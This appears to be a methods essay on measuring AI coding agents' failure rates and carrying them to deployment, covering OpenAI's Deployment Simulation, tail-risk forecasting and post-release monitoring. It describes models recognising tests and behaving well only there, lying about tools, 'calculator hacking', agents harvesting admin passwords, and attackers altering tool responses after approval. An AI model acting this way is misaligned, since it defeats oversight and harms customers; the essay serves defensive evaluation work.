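What researchers already knew when they departed from the plan matters more than the number of departures, which is a poor measure of a study's quality. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* reports this knowledge well by sorting its 20 log entries by time. The team wrote 13 before collecting any live data, six after collection began but before seeing any result for a group, and one after the analysis. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), an audit of prediction models, reports 147 logged amendments, but the high number may be a sign of careful record-keeping.

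Even with a registered plan, results can easily be seen before the analysis is settled. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026), a registered machine-learning experiment, was supposed to hold back all results until sixty systems had finished training, but its software evaluated each one as it finished. The researchers then corrected a denominator from 1,224 to 2,448 after outcomes had been inspected. The correction may well be right, but registration can no longer show that the results didn't influence it, and the researchers acknowledge this.

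Small departures belong in the log too. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a survey of academic AI evaluations, reports that it never applied a planned rule for filling in missing scores and that the rule would have filled in none. Its smaller deviations are in a register available only on request. A public log would let readers judge which deviations are small. For each change, the coding agent's log gives the date, the old and new rules, the reason, the results the decision-maker had seen, and the headline result under both rules.

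If the vendor updates the model midway, the evaluator stops and ends the old sample just before the first run with the new identifier. Suppose this happens after three runs on each of 1,333 tasks, with no failures. With the planned design effect of 1.6, these 3,999 runs are equivalent to about 2,500 independent runs, so the upper limit on the old version's failure rate is 0.12%, slightly higher than the operator wanted. The evaluator then starts a new sample for the new version, which doesn't include any of the earlier runs.

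When a task seems broken, the evaluator first has to find out where the fault came from. If a file was already missing when the customer made the request, the task was impossible from the start and stays in the sample. If the evaluator lost the file while rebuilding the task, somebody who hasn't seen the results should confirm the fault. The evaluator then repairs the task, repeats all three of its runs and reports the failure rate with both the old and the new results. Dropping broken tasks instead would raise the worst-case limit on the failure rate, because any untested task might have been a failure. If 40 of the 3,355 tasks (1.2%) remained untested, that limit would be far above 0.1%.

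An agent may do something harmful that nobody anticipated, such as posting customer records on a public website without changing them. This isn't the registered event, so it doesn't change the headline rate. If real data could escape, staff halt the tests. Otherwise, the evaluator defines the behavior, searches all the runs for further cases, and reports the count prominently as a discovery, not as an estimate of the rate. A new registered evaluation on new tasks can then estimate the rate. Leaving the discovery out because it wasn't in the plan would be much worse than reporting it with a poor estimate.

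Otterson's rule is a good model for handling a single run that halts because of a fault in the test equipment. The evaluator repeats the run once and, if it fails again, records it as missing. The evaluator never repeats a run that produced a valid result. A run that the agent may have crashed stays in the results, as the severity rule requires. Missing runs also count against a pass. If the evaluator confirms one alteration and three runs are missing, there may have been as many as four alterations, and the test is inconclusive.

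## Applying the measured rate to deployment

The coding agent's evaluation measures how often the agent alters production data in a test, but the operator needs to know how often it will do so for customers. Statisticians use "transport" to mean applying a rate measured under one set of conditions to another. A registered plan makes the test result trustworthy, but it doesn't show that customers will see the same rate.

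After release, both the mix of tasks and the failure rate on each kind of task can change. If only the mix has changed, and the operator knows the new share of each kind of task, the operator can reweight the test results to match. Reweighting can't correct for a change in the failure rates, because the test didn't measure the new ones.

### What can change between the test and use

Customers tend to bring harder problems to a better agent, which changes the share of each type of task. They can also change the failure rates, for instance by giving the agent administrator credentials. In the earlier example, if the database had been blocking nine out of ten unauthorised attempts, the credentials would let ten times as many of them succeed.

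A larger tool-call budget raises the risk mainly on tasks that the agent can't finish. Assuming the hazards stay constant, raising the limit from 50 calls to 200 would leave the risk per run at 0.14% on solvable tasks but increase it from 0.32% to 0.49% on impossible ones.

The number of agents matters when they share anything. The test gives every run a fresh copy of the database, whereas production agents may read notes that earlier agents left in the same project. Suppose that in 1 run in 10,000, an agent finds an administrator's password and saves it in those notes. The discovery affects only one run in the test, but in production it could affect every later run in that project.

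The agent may also recognise that it is in a test. If it does so in 90% of test runs and never fails in those runs, the measured failure rate is a tenth of the rate in runs where it does not recognise the test, and adding more runs would not correct this.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced Deployment Simulation, a method that keeps many of these conditions fixed. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

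The team took random conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grader model then labelled that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment, sexual content and lying about tools. The share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour was the forecast rate for the new model. After release, the same grader labelled replies from real conversations with the new model.

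The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 of them took place after GPT-5.4's release, and the study checked its forecasts against the real rates in those conversations. It excluded business customers, users who had not agreed to this use of their data, and conversations with attached files, so the results apply only to the remaining traffic.

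For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the production results. The comparisons for earlier models were retrospective.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's usual tests include Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, Deployment Simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 13 (54%).

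The gap is less impressive than it looks. Only four of the 13 cases come from the blind forecasts for GPT-5.4. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concern extremist content, which those prompts never produced in any of the models, so the predicted change was zero and counted as wrong. Without these three cases, Deployment Simulation scores 9 out of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7 out of 10. The 13 cases cover only disallowed content. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, Deployment Simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the larger changes.

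Predicting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much better than that and others much worse:

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
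| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model uses the browser as a calculator while pretending to search, was too low by a factor of 21. Assuming the previous model's rate would have been off by a factor of three. Deployment Simulation came closer than the previous model's rate for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and its average score was no better. Forecasts are most needed when rates change, and it came closer for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

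To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies to its own production conversations. The model and conversations were the same as in production, so any difference in rates came from the simulated environment. They also compared these replies with GPT-5.4's replies to the older GPT-5.2 conversations to isolate the effect of a change in what users ask. That change alone would have produced errors of at most about 2.5-fold. The largest errors came from the environment, probably because the team generated replies with different software than the production system uses.

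The coding agent's evaluator can use the same check. Before testing a new version, the evaluator runs the current version in the test environment on tasks it logged in production. Alterations are too rare to compare, but the completion rate, calls per run and blocked attempts should match production. If the agent completes 69% of these tasks in production and 50% in the test, the evaluator has to fix the environment first.

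Rates also drift while a model is in use. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although system prompt updates may explain part of this. An operator whose past forecasts have been up to ten times too low could allow for this drift with a safety margin. To keep the rate in use below 0.1%, the operator would require a test rate below 0.01%, which takes about 30,000 runs without a failure instead of 3,000.

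### The lowest rate it can measure

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At exactly that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies has a 37% chance of containing no cases.

The threshold is higher for misbehaviour nobody has thought of yet, because a single odd reply doesn't reveal a pattern. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would detect any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred at least ten times. With 700,000 conversations and an allowance for up to ten new kinds, that gave a threshold of about 1 in 35,000.

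The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's production conversations. Run retrospectively, it would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show the behaviour. This is only one success, and the fault was fairly common, so the assumption about ten occurrences remains largely untested.

### Whether the model can tell that it is in a test

Replaying real conversations removes many of the signs of a test. When GPT-5.2 was asked to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It classed 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from conventional evaluations as tests, often because of obvious cues such as a request to produce a file called solution.py.

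The model's written reasoning showed a similar gap. The model explicitly mentioned an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in two groups of alignment evaluations. On every measure, the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real use.

These figures are encouraging but limited. They come from GPT-5.2 replaying its own conversations, and a model could recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. A model that can recognise a test also doesn't necessarily behave differently in one.

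For the coding agent, tasks drawn from the customer log should look more natural than tasks an engineer invented. The evaluator can ask the model to sort a mixture of test runs and real runs. If the model can reliably tell them apart, the evaluator should identify the cues it uses and remove them before the main test.

### Agents that use tools

Evaluators can test a chatbot by replaying a conversation, because its next reply depends mostly on that conversation. A coding agent is harder to test this way because its next action depends on files, services and databases that have changed since the original run. Giving an unreleased agent access to the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

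Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 runs by coding agents inside OpenAI, all with a complete record of the code. The simulating model could consult the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. A third model saw a real and a simulated ending side by side and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these sources and 49.5% when the simulator had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

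Realistic simulated responses don't guarantee accurate rates. The study found that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often in simulation as in real internal use, but the same model had produced the original runs. A new model may do something its predecessor never tried, and the original run is then little help in simulating a response. The published results for GPT-5.5 are forecasts and don't include a comparison with its later behaviour.

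The coding agent's plan avoids part of this problem, since the agent works on a real copy of the database and the evaluator can see exactly what changes. But payment systems, email and other outside services still have to be simulated, and a run that depends on these services can be trusted only as far as the simulations are accurate.

Outside auditors can't see private logs, so the team also tried replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private conversations. The method correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing but a weak basis for approving a product.

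### Events too rare for the test

An operator with a million runs a year may care about a loss that happens once in 100,000 runs, which is too rare for the coding agent's test to measure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates such risks from queries that come close to causing a failure.

The calculation starts with a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost always get a harmless reply, but it is riskier than one with a probability of 1 in a billion. The elicitation probability can be estimated by sampling many replies. If the behaviour is giving one specific reply, the probability can be calculated directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word of that reply.

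The next step is to see how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries. Write each probability as 10⁻ᵏ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that under fairly general conditions each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies k by the same factor. If k falls from 6 for the riskiest query in 100 to 5 for the riskiest in 1,000, that factor is 5/6, and the forecast continues like this:

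| Riskiest query in | k | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.17 | about 1 in 15,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.47 | about 1 in 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.89 | about 1 in 800 |

Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest measured values of −ln(−ln p), plotted against the logarithm of the share of queries above each value.

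The study tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When it used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of settings, 72% were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more than that. About a third of the forecasts were too low. The study never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and it drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same source.

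Later work has given mixed results. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to measure the probability of harmful replies with fewer samples. They altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful replies more often, then weighted each reply by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000.

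A forecast based on 30% of 7,725 reworded harmful questions accurately predicted the worst case among the other 70%. But the forecast extrapolated to a set only 2.3 times as large, and the 7,725 wordings came from just 309 questions, so the two sets were probably very similar. Wording made a large difference. For one question, the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful reply rose from about 1 in a million to 19% after an innocuous rewording.

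The forecast did worse on real prompts that had been marked as toxic. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) scored each prompt by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest scores was too low for all eleven models they tested. They point out that the forecast relies on the straight line continuing and on the evaluation set containing the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. If a dangerous kind of prompt occurs once in 100 million, an evaluation with a million prompts will probably miss it, and the line will then describe only the other prompts.

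The choice of estimator also depends on whether overestimating or underestimating the failure rate would be worse. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared methods on small models, for events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that searched for an input to trigger the event often found none and returned an estimate of zero. Another method tended to overestimate, which made it the better choice when underestimating was much worse than overestimating.

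For the coding agent, extrapolation can show which tasks need more runs. It shouldn't be used to decide whether the agent passes, because if the evaluation is missing a kind of task, the forecast failure rate could be far too low and nothing in the data would show it.

### Adversaries who adapt

A failure rate measured on a random sample of customers' tasks can understate the risk from an attacker, who picks the tasks that work. In the earlier example of concentrated risk, the average chance of an alteration was 0.12% per run, but an attacker who finds one of the risky tasks has a 12% chance per run and a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 runs.

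Testing an agent on the tasks an attacker prefers doesn't solve the problem if the attacker can wait until the evaluation is over. Singh considers an attacker who can change what an agent reads, for example by editing a tool's response. This attacker changes nothing during the evaluation and starts only after the evaluator has approved the agent. The evaluation results therefore have exactly the same distribution as they would without an attacker, so no statistical method can detect the threat from them.

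Suppose that the agent causes harm at rate p without interference and at a higher rate v under attack, and that the evaluator approves an unattacked agent with probability at least 1 − γ. Over H uninspected runs that follow approval, the expected number of extra events is at least

H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)

For the coding agent, let p be 0.01% and v be 50%. If its runs are independent, the agent has a 92% chance of passing the planned test. Over 10,000 runs that the attacker can reach, the expected number of extra alterations is 10,000 × 0.4999 × 0.92, or about 4,600. A stricter test lowers this number only if it also approves fewer unattacked agents.

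The result holds only if the attacker keeps access, can tell when approval has happened, and knows that later events won't reverse it. The timing may be easy to learn. In one of Singh's experiments, a language model played the attacker and received only noisy hints about whether the evaluation was over. On average, the model estimated a 7% probability that the evaluation was over while it was still running, and 74% after it had ended. In another experiment, with a simulated banking agent, attacks that began after approval caused about two extra security violations for every four tasks.

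The same reasoning applies to a model that recognises tests and behaves well only in them, since its test results would also look like those of a safe model.

In such cases, a measured rate is still useful, but only as an estimate for ordinary use or for attacks like those in the test. Protection against an adaptive attacker has to come from continued monitoring, the power to withdraw approval, and limits on what the attacker can reach. Singh shows that a suitable monitor with permanent revocation can keep the excess number of events within a limit that grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so 100 times as many tasks would raise the limit about 10 times.

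In a test where the attacker could see the monitor's rule and its current reading, monitoring reduced violations from 12 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks. Part of that reduction may be because agents did fewer tasks after revocation. Limiting access is simpler where possible. A read-only password protects the database no matter when the attacker acts, provided the agent can't obtain another password.

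### Checking the forecast after release

The operator can test the rate carried over from the evaluation by counting alterations in production. It knows its exposure from its own logs, so it doesn't need the proxies that researchers use for public incident data. Before release, the operator needs to set a forecast interval, the number of runs to count over, and a rule for what happens if the result falls outside that interval.

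The deployment check should use the same severity rule and graders as the test. The live database has to label each change with the run that made it, because many people change the database at once and a script can't isolate a run's changes by comparing the database before and after. Waiting for complaints would undermine the check, because customers may report only a fraction of the alterations.

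Suppose that the coding agent passed its test with one alteration in 10,065 runs, which gives a forecast of about 0.01%. A tenfold error would put the true rate at 0.1%, the highest that the operator tolerates. The check should have at least a 95% chance of revealing such an error and at most about a 5% chance of a false alarm:

| Error to reveal | Production runs needed | Raise the alarm at |
|---|---|---|
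| Tenfold, treating the forecast of 0.01% as exact | 6,300 | 3 alterations |
| Tenfold, allowing for chance in the test as well | 13,200 | 8 alterations |
| Twofold, treating the forecast of 0.01% as exact | 157,000 | 23 alterations |

The operator should use the middle row, because one alteration is weak evidence for a rate of exactly 0.01%. Suppose that eight alterations occur in 13,200 production runs, for a total of nine including the one from the test. If the test and production rates were the same, each of the nine would have had a 57% chance of occurring in production, and the chance of at least eight occurring there would be 4.8%. The forecast interval is therefore zero to seven alterations. These calculations assume independent runs, so the evaluator should simulate the effect of similar tasks and widen the interval if necessary.

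At a million runs a year, 13,200 runs take about five days. The operator can act as soon as the eighth alteration occurs, as with the third failure in the test. At a true rate of 0.1%, the eighth alteration would occur after about three days on average.

Finding no alterations wouldn't confirm the forecast, since there is a 27% chance of finding none even if the rate is exactly 0.01%. Finding none could also mean that the logging has failed, which the operator can check by planting a few alterations in a dummy account, as in the test.

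Williams and colleagues registered how they would score their forecasts, using production data from the second and third weeks after release. An operator needs to start counting on the first day and register what it will do about a miss. For the coding agent, the rule could be:

- At the eighth alteration, the operator removes the agent's write access and informs customers. A single Level 3 loss has the same effect, whatever the count.
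- The evaluator reruns a random sample of recent production tasks in the test environment. If alterations are now common there too, the tasks have probably changed, and the evaluator updates the task distribution.
- If the test environment still shows a low rate, the evaluator looks for a difference in permissions or shared files, signs that the agent recognises the test, or an attacker.
- The agent regains write access only after passing a new registered evaluation on new tasks.

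Monitoring has to continue after the first 13,200 runs, because customers, tasks and attackers will keep changing. Repeating the same check every five days would produce too many false alarms over a year, so the operator should switch to a sequential boundary that accounts for repeated checks.
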